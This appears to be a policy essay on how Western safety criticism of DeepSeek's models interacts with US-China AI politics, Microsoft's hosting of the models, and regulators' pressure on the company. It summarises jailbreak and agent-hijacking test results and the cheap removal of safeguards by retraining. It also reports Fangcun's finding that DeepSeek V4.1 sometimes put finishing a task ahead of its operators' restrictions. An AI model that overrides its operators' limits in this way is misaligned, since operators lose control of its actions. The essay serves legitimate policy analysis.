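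Chinese and Western views of AI risks are closer than the quarrel suggests. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, released in September 2025, warns that AI could help terrorists learn about biological and chemical weapons, and that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe this as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. The framework is not binding, and they expect political content to remain the regulators' first concern. But when Western testers show that R1's refusals are easy to remove, they are describing a danger that a Chinese standards body has also acknowledged.

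### The case for publishing anyway

American politicians and companies were talking about a race long before anyone tested R1. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) recorded growing rhetoric about an AI arms race and cited Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI will lead the world. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) warned that a race makes precautions less likely whether it is real or "a mere narrative", which is essentially the worry discussed here. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement telling Trump that America "Must Win the AI War" on 21 January 2025, ten days before Cisco published its test. Politicians and companies would have had almost as much material for talk of a race if no tester had published results.

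Not publishing would have harmed users more. A company about to connect R1-0528 to its email needs to know how much more easily CAISI hijacked it than the American models, however Lutnick uses that result. Publication also seems to have led some other Chinese developers to restore their models' refusals on biology questions. And if safety researchers stop writing about DeepSeek, the remaining critics will mostly be security vendors, rival companies and politicians, who have more reason to exaggerate.

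The same findings can support cooperation. Carnegie's analysts expect Chinese models to soon pose risks comparable to those of American models, and write that a model built "in San Francisco or Shenzhen" can cause catastrophic harm anywhere. If a criminal in Ohio can get help from a model made in Hangzhou, Americans have an interest in how DeepSeek tests its models, and Chinese officials have the same interest in OpenAI's testing. Rendall and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the risk of losing control of AI, since a misaligned system would threaten whichever country built it.

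McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that this shared interest will not get far. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he predicts that Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith, and he recommends combining a narrow dialogue with maximum pressure through export controls. If so, careful wording by Western testers will earn little goodwill in Beijing. But if he is wrong about Beijing, his policy would confirm the Chinese suspicion that American safety talk is about chips. The 2026 talks have not run long enough to show whether his prediction is right.

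### What happened in 2026

If criticism of Chinese models fed the race strongly, two years of bad results for DeepSeek should have made talks between the governments less likely. Talks opened anyway, while Trump went on resisting limits at home:

| 2026 | Towards talks or caution | Towards the race |
|---|---|---|
| May | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to open government talks on AI | Trump postpones the order on voluntary model testing, citing the lead over China |
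| September | The two sides hold a first dialogue and agree on a channel for reporting AI incidents; heads and employees of American laboratories call for slower development | Trump says the country will not be putting on the brakes |
| November | Trump and Xi agree that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI | Washington restricts China's remote access to chips; Trump opposes anything that would "stifle" the technology |

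The May agreement promised to end a two-year freeze in direct talks on AI safety, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The party newspaper People's Daily welcomed the idea on 1 June, though the title of Trivium China's *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026) suggests that the welcome had limits. The first meeting took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

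The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese State Council's almost identical text called it the "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said in November that he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Western critics have wanted DeepSeek to have this kind of knowledge. But as of 17 November, neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

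Two days later Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries had just objected to the new rule on remote access to chips. Beijing could evidently protest about chips and discuss safety in the same week. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" and needed careful management, and that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

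DeepSeek's safety record seems to have played little part in any of this. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026), MacCarthy and Schonander gave Anthropic's Mythos as the reason for talks. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, a China technology specialist said the channel might cover autonomous agents breaking into websites, and the article's example was the attack on Hugging Face by agents built with OpenAI's models. American laboratories likewise called for slower development because of what their own systems could do. Amodei had been one of DeepSeek's sharpest critics, but he still asked for a slower pace in a September essay, and Altman agreed.

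But these events cannot show that the criticism was harmless, because nobody knows how 2026 would have gone without it. Trump wanted trade deals and had good relations with Xi, so the talks could have gone ahead despite any damage from the criticism. The freeze of 2024 to 2026 overlapped with the worst headlines about DeepSeek, but also with the arrival of an administration that at first dismissed AI safety. Talks also do not rule out a race, since governments often compete and negotiate at the same time. We would learn more from an experiment that described the same test result to different groups of people in different words, then asked them whether America should regulate its own laboratories.

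### One finding in several wordings

Cisco's test would suit such an experiment, because people have already described it in very different ways. Each of the first three wordings below paraphrases a real one, the fourth is made up for comparison, and all of them are defensible:

| Wording | What a reader might conclude |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek failed every single security test (Futurism) | This company is uniquely careless |
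| DeepSeek's models more willingly explain how to commit crimes (OpenAI, to the White House) | Chinese AI is a threat, so American AI must win |
| R1 did not do considerably worse than Llama and GPT-4o (CX Today) | Several developers, two of them American, have a problem |
| Two open-weight models, Meta's and DeepSeek's, answered nearly every harmful request; anyone using either should add a filter | Add the filter, and ask both companies to do better |

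OpenAI's wording is the most likely to be read as part of a US–China race, because it leaves out OpenAI's own model and appears in a document about beating China. The fourth wording is just as clear about DeepSeek's result, but it groups the models by how their developers release them, which is more useful to a buyer than grouping them by country.

Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety company, tested DeepSeek's version 4.1 and found it much safer than earlier models, although it sometimes prioritised finishing a task over its operators' restrictions. Fangcun's chief executive told Global Times that the test did not point to problems specific to DeepSeek and that he wanted to highlight "common problems" of large models. This framing gives no support to the idea of a race, and DeepSeek's engineers could accept it without embarrassment. But it is a little too lenient, because if other developers' models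 break their operators' rules less often, the phrase "common problems" would obscure that difference and DeepSeek would be under less pressure to improve.

Western testers need not go that far. They can name the model and include an American model that did badly, if there is one. When the American models did much better, as in CAISI's test of malicious requests, testers have to say so, and politicians can quote the result however it is worded. Testers can still leave out the word "adversary" and the case for chip controls, since neither describes how the model behaves.

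## Can critics put pressure on the Western companies that host DeepSeek's models?

Critics can press the hosts more easily than they can press DeepSeek, and at least one host has changed its advice to customers because of published safety tests. Microsoft, for example, answers to Western customers, staff, shareholders and legislators. But a host controls only its own copy of a model. Its filters can protect businesses that use the model and block casual misuse, but they do little against attackers who are prepared to run the weights themselves.

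### From Hangzhou to a Western user

In November 2026 Baseten, a San Francisco hosting company, began offering DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash through Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's catalogue of AI models for businesses. Suppose an insurer chooses it for an assistant that answers questions about claims. The model would reach a user like this:

1. DeepSeek publishes the weights, usually on Hugging Face, the main download site for open models.
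2. Baseten runs a copy.
3. Microsoft lists the model, bills the insurer and supplies security controls.
4. The insurer builds the assistant.
5. A policyholder types a question, probably with no idea that a DeepSeek model will answer it.

Baseten, Microsoft and the insurer could each filter users' questions and the model's answers. DeepSeek sees none of these exchanges and, under a licence as permissive as R1's, earns nothing from them. If Microsoft dropped the model, DeepSeek would lose some standing but no income, and it might gain customers for its own paid service.

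Developers can also reach DeepSeek's models in fewer steps. They can use a router, a service that passes each request on to a company running the chosen model. The best known is OpenRouter, which takes a fee of about 5%. They can also use DeepSeek's own API in China, or download the weights and run the models themselves.

These routes make it hard to tell who depends on DeepSeek. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, pointed out that a company can download a model once, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Its investigators found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track.

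### How much traffic there is

OpenRouter publishes the most useful numbers. Chinese open models accounted for 1.2% of its traffic in late 2024 and nearly 30% at their peak in 2025, according to a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reported in ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*. In June 2026 the research firm Sacra put the share at over half (*OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, 2026). Chinese models took all top five places in July, and their share had passed 60% by August, according to Minevich's *The AI ‘death zone’ is here* (2026).

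DeepSeek was the largest Chinese supplier in Sacra's figures, at about 3 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) a day. That was roughly 36% of OpenRouter's traffic, which totaled about 250 trillion tokens a month. In the week after its release on 17 October, V4.1 Flash processed about 33.6 trillion tokens, or 4.8 trillion a day, more than any other model. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* attributes that count to Fangcun AI.

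The sources disagree on the figures. Sacra puts the Chinese share at only about 2% in mid-2025, which is hard to reconcile with a peak of nearly 30% that year. Minevich gives OpenRouter's total as more than 20 trillion tokens a week, while Sacra's monthly figure works out to about 58 trillion a week. The rise is not in doubt, but any single percentage is approximate.

The ARY News headline is also wrong to call these shares of "global usage". OpenRouter serves developers who like to compare models, and Sacra describes many of them switching to cheaper ones for easier tasks. The figures leave out people who use ChatGPT and companies that run DeepSeek on their own computers. One automated agent working overnight can also process more text than hundreds of people chatting. The totals count tokens by model, so they don't show how much of DeepSeek's traffic ran on Western servers and how much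 ran in China.

### What Microsoft told its customers

Microsoft added R1 to its catalogue within weeks of the model's release. Microsoft claimed in *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry* that R1 had undergone "rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations", but gave no results. The company turned on a content filter by default and let customers opt out.

A buyer in early February 2025 therefore had Microsoft's assurance and Cisco's score of 50 successful attacks out of 50, with no way to reconcile them. Both could have been right, since Microsoft may have found the same weakness and relied on the filter to cover it. But Microsoft's announcement also promised smaller distilled versions of R1 that customers could run on their own PCs, where a filter in Microsoft's cloud would presumably not apply.

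Microsoft (2025) followed in February with a post on securing DeepSeek, saying that its hosting safeguards were designed to keep customers' data inside Azure, its cloud service. This addressed the complaint about data in China but not the one about weak refusals.

The clearest effect of safety testing came that June, when Microsoft added the updated R1-0528. Microsoft (2025) suggested that customers use the filter and run independent evaluations, because researchers had found that the model scored lower than others on safety and jailbreak benchmarks, though about the same as the original R1. This was a modest victory for critics, since Microsoft still sold the model and put the advice in one sentence near the end of a product announcement, without giving numbers or naming the researchers.

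Microsoft's *Safety evaluations transparency note* also states that open models from Hugging Face or from Fireworks AI, another hosting company, are "Non-Microsoft Products" that Microsoft has not evaluated. The note tells customers to do their own risk and safety evaluations for every model, including those Microsoft sells directly. This is sensible advice for a large bank, but a ten-person company that chose Microsoft to avoid such work will probably ignore it.

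According to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot Cowork moves to usage-based billing and may tap DeepSeek*, which relays a report by Axios, by June 2026 Microsoft was considering DeepSeek's V4 as a cheaper option in its office assistant Copilot Cowork. Microsoft had fine-tuned the version under consideration and would host it itself. Copilot Cowork is built on technology from Anthropic, which had accused DeepSeek four months earlier of distilling Claude. Microsoft said that DeepSeek would be optional, that data would stay in its cloud and that it had added safeguards against bias.

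Corporate customers and members of Congress are likely to ask about data and bias first. Baseten's offer in November went further on data by promising to store no prompts or responses. This helps protect confidentiality, but it also means nobody can check later who asked about nerve agents. A filter can still block a request as it arrives, but without records it is much harder to spot a pattern across weeks of innocent-looking requests.

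### Testing the version that people buy

Anyone with an account can test a hosted model, and a test like Cisco's costs less than $50. But much of the best-known work did not test the versions that Western companies host. CAISI and CrowdStrike ran DeepSeek's weights without a host's filters, and Fangcun used DeepSeek's own API. Those were reasonable ways to learn about the model, but the results don't show what Azure's version, for example, will do.

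Critics could test the hosts by sending the same requests and attacks to several companies' copies of one DeepSeek model, with filters on and off. Since the hosts sell the same weights, differences in the results would mostly come from the hosts' own choices. A host with a bad score could fix the problem within days without waiting for DeepSeek, and would have a commercial reason to do so because cautious buyers could get the same model from a rival. The results would not compare countries, so they would be of little use to anyone arguing for an AI race.

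Such a ranking would also help people who want the laxest host, though probably only a little, because a determined abuser can find it by trying each host in turn.

### Contracts and legal duties

A customer can write a contract that requires the host to keep the filter on, give notice before changing the model, and keep certain models off limits to the customer's staff. Microsoft's software already lets administrators restrict specific models in its catalogue. Such contracts are private, so outsiders can't tell how many buyers have asked for these terms.

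A host can enforce its terms on customers more easily than a developer can enforce a model's licence. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, cites the example of Meta, whose licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models. Users in China allegedly used them for military purposes anyway. Meta could not switch off those copies, but a host that catches a customer breaking its terms can close the account.

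The law has so far placed more demands on developers than on hosts. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Özcan and colleagues explain that, because open weights are so hard to monitor once released, the code encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and telling downstream users about risks. This helps hosts only if developers write the warnings. Microsoft's warning about R1-0528 cited outside researchers rather than DeepSeek.

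There is a good case for requiring companies that modify a model to repeat its safety tests. Özcan and colleagues cite research showing that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training by fine-tuning it, and that standard evaluations often miss the damage. A company that adapts V4 for its customers could therefore unknowingly sell a model less safe than the one it downloaded. Repeating the tests would cost little compared with the fine-tuning itself. Only legislators or regulators can impose this requirement, however, and in mid-2025 Özcan and colleagues found no enforceable American framework specifically for open-weight models.

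### Procurement and Congress

Governments have used their buying power far more than any other means of pressure. The Homeland Security order against DeepSeek also affects hosts, because running the model on American servers does not exempt it. According to MeriTalk, the order does not apply to purchases by the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies.

The exceptions might still help a careful host. An agency can request one if it has a "compelling justification", a phrase quoted by CyberScoop, and according to ExecutiveGov the request must outline alternative steps to reduce the risks. An agency could in principle propose a filtered copy on American servers. This would be the only point in the process where a host's safeguards could count in its favour, so critics who care more about safeguards than nationality could press for published criteria for granting exceptions.

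A bill in Congress, the No Adversarial AI Act, would ban every model from a "foreign adversary" from federal systems, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). Adding filters to a model would not exempt it. The bill had not passed by October 2026.

The congressional inquiry that began in April 2026 put more direct pressure on companies. The two House committees requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, and reviewed the companies' internal evaluation records. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the three had used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. None immediately answered her request for comment.

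A committee that can read Airbnb's evaluation records could ask whether Airbnb tested its model for hijacking, what it found and what it did about it. But the chairmen mainly want American companies to stop using Chinese models. They compare the models to the Huawei and ZTE equipment that Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace.

Two of their 12 recommendations would help safety critics, whatever one thinks of the rest. One is an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which would let a customer see that the insurer's assistant runs on DeepSeek. A buyer who doesn't know which model is in a product cannot test that model. The other is systematic evaluation of Chinese models, which would give hosts better evidence to cite than "researchers have found".

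### Taking a model down

A host can remove a model from its catalogue at once, and all its customers then lose access through that host. Microsoft has so far added models instead, despite eighteen months of poor test results. Its catalogue went from R1 to R1-0528 and, by November 2026, to V4.1 Flash, alongside models from Zhipu and Moonshot.

Apple and Google could drop the DeepSeek app from their stores, which would help people worried about their data but would not affect the models on Azure or anyone using DeepSeek's API. Hugging Face could take down the weights, but copies would probably survive, as they did with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Removal makes more sense before a dangerous model has spread, but a host usually has only days to test it in that time.

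### The unfiltered copy

A serious attacker will avoid the filtered version. The House committee estimated that someone could strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, which most teenagers couldn't afford but a criminal gang easily could. The committee also cited public reports that an attacker had breached several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October 2026 with an AI tool running on a DeepSeek model. A commercial host might have noticed the attack if the requests went through its service, but no host could have noticed if the attacker used a private copy.

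Hosts can do the most about complaints in which the user is the victim. A company whose email agent gets hijacked wants the filter on, as does a programmer who doesn't want to ship insecure code, so neither has a reason to look for an unfiltered copy. When the user is the attacker, a host can stop impulsive or incompetent attackers and possibly make misuse harder for the rest.

Some people object that pressing hosts is counterproductive because it pushes users towards copies with no filter. The usual reply is that most people choose convenience. The OpenRouter figures partly support this. Developers who could download DeepSeek's weights for free send trillions of tokens a day through OpenRouter, which charges a fee. Running a model of V4's size also takes expensive hardware and the expertise to use it.

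But a user who leaves one host can easily switch to another on OpenRouter, perhaps one with no filter, or use DeepSeek's own API, without having to run the model at home. The House committee found that the United States has no open-weight alternative that matches the Chinese models on price and performance, so users whose host drops DeepSeek may not switch to an American model. Some would send their prompts to China instead, which the critics of DeepSeek's data practices wanted to prevent.

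The objection is therefore much stronger against removing the models than against filtering them. A default filter does little harm to an honest business, and few would move elsewhere to avoid it. Critics would do better to ask hosts for default filters, published tests of the hosted version and enough monitoring to catch repeated abuse. Microsoft could already provide some evidence on the size of the problem, since it presumably knows what share of its DeepSeek customers turn the filter off.

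## Which outside pressures have changed what DeepSeek does?

Outsiders got DeepSeek to change something at least four times between January 2025 and April 2026. A security firm got it to lock a database, South Korea's privacy regulator got it to rewrite its privacy policy, Italy's consumer regulator got it to add warnings to its chatbot, and the reviewers of a scientific paper got it to say more about R1's safety. In all four cases, DeepSeek had something to gain or lose and had to give up little to do what the outsider wanted. None of these changes made a DeepSeek model harder to jailbreak. Over the same period, DeepSeek did not visibly react to the jailbreak tests and scorecards that criticised it in public.

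### An open database

In January 2025, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz examined DeepSeek's internet-facing systems. Within minutes, Fortune (2025) reported, they found a database that anyone could open without a password. Wiz said it contained more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats and secret keys, which programs use as passwords. A visitor could have taken full control of the database. According to CyberScoop, the logs went back to 6 January, and DeepSeek secured the database within hours of hearing from Wiz.

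Wiz had no authority over DeepSeek, but DeepSeek had its own reason to close the open database that Wiz reported. The database exposed company secrets as well as users' chats, and closing it probably took only a few hours. Wiz told DeepSeek before it told the public, so its announcement didn't alert thieves while the database was still open. Wiz sells security, like the firms that published jailbreak tests, so it had much the same commercial motive.

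A private warning about a jailbreak could not have worked so quickly, because DeepSeek cannot patch the copies of R1 that people have already downloaded.

### South Korea suspends the app

On 31 January 2025, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission, which had legal power over the app, formally demanded that DeepSeek comply with the law, according to Information Security Buzz. On 15 February, Google's and Apple's app stores stopped offering the app in South Korea. Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information* reported that downloads would resume once the service met the country's privacy law. The website stayed open throughout.

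The commission announced its findings on 24 April. DeepSeek had sent users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). The data included the text of users' prompts, and DeepSeek had not asked permission, as Lee and Yim (2025), in *South Korea says DeepSeek transferred user data, prompts without consent*, reported for Reuters. The commission told the company to do three things:

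- find a legal basis for sending data abroad
- delete the prompts it had already transferred
- publish its privacy policy in Korean

It also gave non-binding advice, such as to delete data collected from children, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025).

DeepSeek published a Korean-language policy four days after the final list of recommendations, and downloads resumed the same day. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reported that DeepSeek had accepted the recommendations only in part. The episode lasted 87 days from the first formal demand. The two sides had presumably settled most of the final list beforehand, since DeepSeek acted on it so quickly.

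By the time the commission reported, DeepSeek had also added age checks and fixed several security flaws that foreign media had criticised. This is one of the few signs that published criticism reached the company's engineers, but a regulator was investigating at the same time and may have prompted the changes instead.

Liang said in 2024 that winning users was not his main purpose, yet his company made an effort to return to the Korean app stores. The commission seems to have been pleased with the result. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* reports that the commission presented the case in November 2025 in the final review of a competition for good public administration, and describes DeepSeek's suspension of the app as voluntary.

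### Italy tries twice

Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, had much less success. When it questioned DeepSeek, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January 2025, the Garante called this reply "entirely unsatisfactory" (Garante, 2025), ordered DeepSeek to restrict its use of Italians' data and opened an investigation.

According to datenschutz notizen, a German privacy-law blog, Italian app stores no longer offered the app by then, but Italians were still using the website, which was enough to bring DeepSeek under European privacy law. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, found that DeepSeek had published its privacy policy only in English and had failed to cooperate, giving no details of how it processed personal data.

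In June Italy's consumer and competition authority, the AGCM, opened a case against the same two DeepSeek companies, one in Hangzhou and one in Beijing. It alleged that they had not clearly warned users that the chatbot can invent things, a fault known as hallucination. Failing to give a clear warning could count as an unfair commercial practice, according to ECC-Net Italy's *Antitrust launches investigation into DeepSeek over lack of disclosure on “Hallucinations”*.

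This time DeepSeek did not claim that the law didn't apply to it. It argued that hallucinations are unavoidable for every AI developer and that it was already improving its training data and letting its models look up sources, according to the advertising-law blog GALA. It then proposed commitments, which the AGCM made binding when it closed the case in January 2026, as Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek* (2026) reported. DeepSeek promised to put permanent disclaimers in its chatbot and invest in technology to reduce false answers, Reuters reported in April. The AGCM made no finding that DeepSeek had broken the law. The authority could fine DeepSeek if the company did not comply within 120 days, according to The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI*.

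DeepSeek brushed off the Garante but bargained with the AGCM, although both were Italian regulators with legal powers and were dealing with the same two companies. The Garante's privacy questions arrived in the week when R1 made DeepSeek world famous, and a small company may have answered them badly. By the time the AGCM acted in June, DeepSeek had been through the Korean case. It also had more to lose by giving in to the Garante, because admitting that European privacy law applied would have invited every other privacy regulator in the EU to pursue it. Adding a disclaimer for the AGCM conceded very little, and the AGCM offered a way to end the case without an admission of guilt.

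The AGCM closed similar cases against France's Mistral and a Turkish company, so its demand did not single out Chinese AI. That may have made the demand easier for DeepSeek to accept, though the company's reasons are not public.

### The reviewers at Nature

DeepSeek posted its paper on R1 online in January 2025, and the journal Nature published a revised version on 17 September. Before publishing a paper, Nature sends it to independent experts, and its editors can refuse to publish until the authors address the experts' comments. In response, DeepSeek's team toned down language that made the model sound like a person and clarified technical details, including the kinds of data it was trained on and its safety. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of a report by Nature's own journalists, gives this account.

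R1 was thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review. One of the reviewers, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, said that without more openness of this kind, it is very hard to judge whether such systems pose risks.

The revised paper reported safety tests of R1 and V3, using standard benchmarks and DeepSeek's own tests. The tests showed that open models are particularly vulnerable to malicious attacks, according to Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025). DeepSeek thus published much the same finding in a scientific journal eight months after the security firms' reports. The paper was useful to outsiders because DeepSeek's own account of its training methods gives no test results.

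DeepSeek's researchers also answered the House China committee's accusation that the company had distilled American models. They told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model had learned from web pages, which would include text written by other AI systems. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found their account as convincing as anything in a published paper. Tunstall couldn't be completely sure but thought other laboratories' results showed that DeepSeek's method worked without such copying. The replies don't address Anthropic's 2026 accusation, which concerned Claude.

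DeepSeek presumably agreed to the reviewers' changes because it wanted a paper in Nature. Liang had said that publishing openly earned the company respect, and few journals bring more respect than Nature. Security firms and government critics could offer nothing comparable.

The commentary summarised in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* found that the revised paper still had limited safety evaluations and an opaque account of its training data.

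### The scorecards

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, gave DeepSeek an F in its July 2026 *AI Safety Index*. The company scored 0.47 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. It had received a D, or 1.02, in the December 2025 index.

The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities and whether it protects whistleblowers. Seven experts then graded the companies in six areas, each grading only the areas they knew and deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then averaged the six results. DeepSeek got a D− for current harms and for information sharing, and an F for risk assessment, safety frameworks, existential safety and governance.

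*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), scores developers only on how open they are, not on how safe their models are. Developers get one point for each item they disclose from a list of 100. DeepSeek scored 32, below the average of 41.

| Developer | Safety Index, December 2025 | Safety Index, July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey? | Transparency Index, December 2025 |
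|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | No | 32 of 100 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) | Yes | Not scored |
| Alibaba | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) | No | 26 of 100 |
| xAI (American, for comparison) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | No | 14 of 100 |

DeepSeek's score on the Safety Index fell further than any other company's, but its practice did not necessarily get worse. Seven of the eight companies graded both times scored lower in 2026, after the institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and a new expert joined the panel. The institute relies mainly on public information and acknowledges that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice, so a company that tests carefully but publishes nothing would get much the same grade as one that does not test.

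On 20 April 2026 the Future of Life Institute e-mailed nine companies a 35-question survey, giving them a chance to supply missing information, and five answered. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that DeepSeek did not. DeepSeek had not answered in July 2025 either, although Zhipu did, according to the institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that DeepSeek did not immediately respond to press questions about the December 2025 grades, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did not either.

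DeepSeek seems to have had little to gain by answering the 2026 survey. Zhipu filled it in and scored 0.88, while Alibaba ignored it and scored 0.87. The institute then gave both of them and DeepSeek the same three recommendations, word for word: publish a safety framework and governance structure, do proactive safety research instead of leaving safety to regulators, and set up a whistleblower policy. DeepSeek's engineers would learn little from these about how to raise its grade.

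Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the survey was already affecting internal discussions at companies and that the number taking part showed that they cared. That may be true of the five that answered. Mistral, which also got an F, objected that the index penalises open-weight developers. This is a fair objection to some indicators, such as the one on whether a company stops people from removing a model's safeguards by retraining it, since a developer that publishes its weights can do almost nothing about that. But an open developer can publish the results of dangerous-capability tests just as a closed one can.

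In December 2026, five months after the institute recommended a safety framework, DeepSeek published conditions for releasing its strongest models. It is unclear from the timing whether the index prompted them, because an outside risk assessment that DeepSeek had commissioned came out in between.

The Stanford team likewise asked companies to report on their own practices. DeepSeek did not, so the team prepared its report with help from an AI agent. Only 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report in 2025, down from 74% the year before, and Anthropic was among those that did not submit one. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher, so DeepSeek would probably have scored above its 32 if it had cooperated.

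The 2024 edition of the Stanford index is the best evidence that scorecards can change what companies do. The companies it covered published new information on an average of 16.6 of its 100 indicators. But those companies had agreed to take part, and DeepSeek was not yet in the index.

The Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives DeepSeek a point for disclosing where it got its synthetic training data (text written by AI models), partly because the *Nature* paper had clarified which models wrote that text.

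AI Lab Watch, a third scorecard, rated how well leading laboratories were working to prevent catastrophic risks. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran it, had last updated it in September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. Without updates, the scorecard gives companies no reason to improve.

### What the successes have in common

In the successful cases, the outsider wanted something specific, wrote to the company directly, and had some influence over something DeepSeek cared about. The table shows which of these features each case had. The last row comes from Stanford's report on DeepSeek, which notes that someone asked on the code-sharing site GitHub for the name of the program that collects DeepSeek's training text from the web.

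| Who asked | Specific request? | Sent to DeepSeek? | What DeepSeek could gain or lose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiz | Yes | Yes | Its own secrets | Fixed within hours |
| South Korea's privacy regulator | Yes | Yes | App downloads | Partly complied after 87 days |
| Italy's consumer regulator | Yes | Yes | Fines, or a closed case with no finding against it | Binding promises after about seven months |
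| Nature's reviewers | Yes | Yes, through the journal | A paper in Nature | Published the details about eight months after the first version |
| Italy's privacy regulator | Yes | Yes | Use of Italians' data | Denied that the law applied |
| Cisco | No | No sign that it was | Bad publicity | None visible |
| Future of Life Institute | Survey yes, recommendations less so | Yes | A grade | No answer |
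| Stanford's index | Yes | Yes | A score | No report |
| GitHub user | Yes | Yes | Nothing | No answer |

Influence over something DeepSeek wanted seems to matter most, since every successful attempt had it and most of the failed ones did not. A specific request sent to the right place was not enough. The GitHub user asked for a single name, which DeepSeek could have typed in a few seconds, and got no reply. Italy's privacy regulator is the exception because it had influence and still got nothing at first, perhaps because giving in would have burdened DeepSeek far more than translating a policy or adding a disclaimer.

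That suggests DeepSeek's responses may instead depend on how much work a change takes. Closing a database, translating a policy, adding a warning and writing extra pages all take little work. Training a model to resist jailbreaks takes researchers' time and computing power, and even the best laboratories have not fully managed it. DeepSeek could hardly have missed the results in Cisco's blog post, yet it ignored them, and it might have ignored a polite private request about R1's refusals too. CAISI found the updated R1, released four months after Cisco's post, still easy to jailbreak. Fangcun AI's results for V4.1 were better, but they came in late 2026, and too much had changed by then to credit Cisco.

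Ease alone doesn't explain the results either, because answering a survey is easy and DeepSeek has not done it. The four successes are consistent with a company that does easy things when it has a reason to and skips them otherwise. Many companies inside and outside China behave this way. Anthropic and xAI have also skipped some of these surveys.

Nine cases cannot settle much, and these are not a fair sample because regulators and security firms publicize their successes. If a researcher e-mailed DeepSeek about a dangerous answer, the public would probably not hear of it, whether the company quietly fixed the next model or never replied. Public pressure can work too, since public benchmarks seem to have prompted Tencent and ByteDance to restore their models' refusals on biology questions.

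The larger limitation is that none of the four successes changed a model. Three concerned users' data or what DeepSeek told people about its chatbot. The fourth, at Nature, led to the publication of safety results, which help outsiders judge the risk but do not reduce it. DeepSeek's promise to invest in reducing hallucinations comes closest to a change in a model, but a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes is not necessarily less willing to help a criminal.

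A critic worried about bioweapons could try to copy the features that worked. Anthropic could privately send DeepSeek the kinds of questions its models should have refused, then give it a few months to retrain them before publishing the result. That would give DeepSeek a chance to avoid an embarrassing headline. It would also test private requests better than any of the nine cases, because the change would require DeepSeek to give something up.

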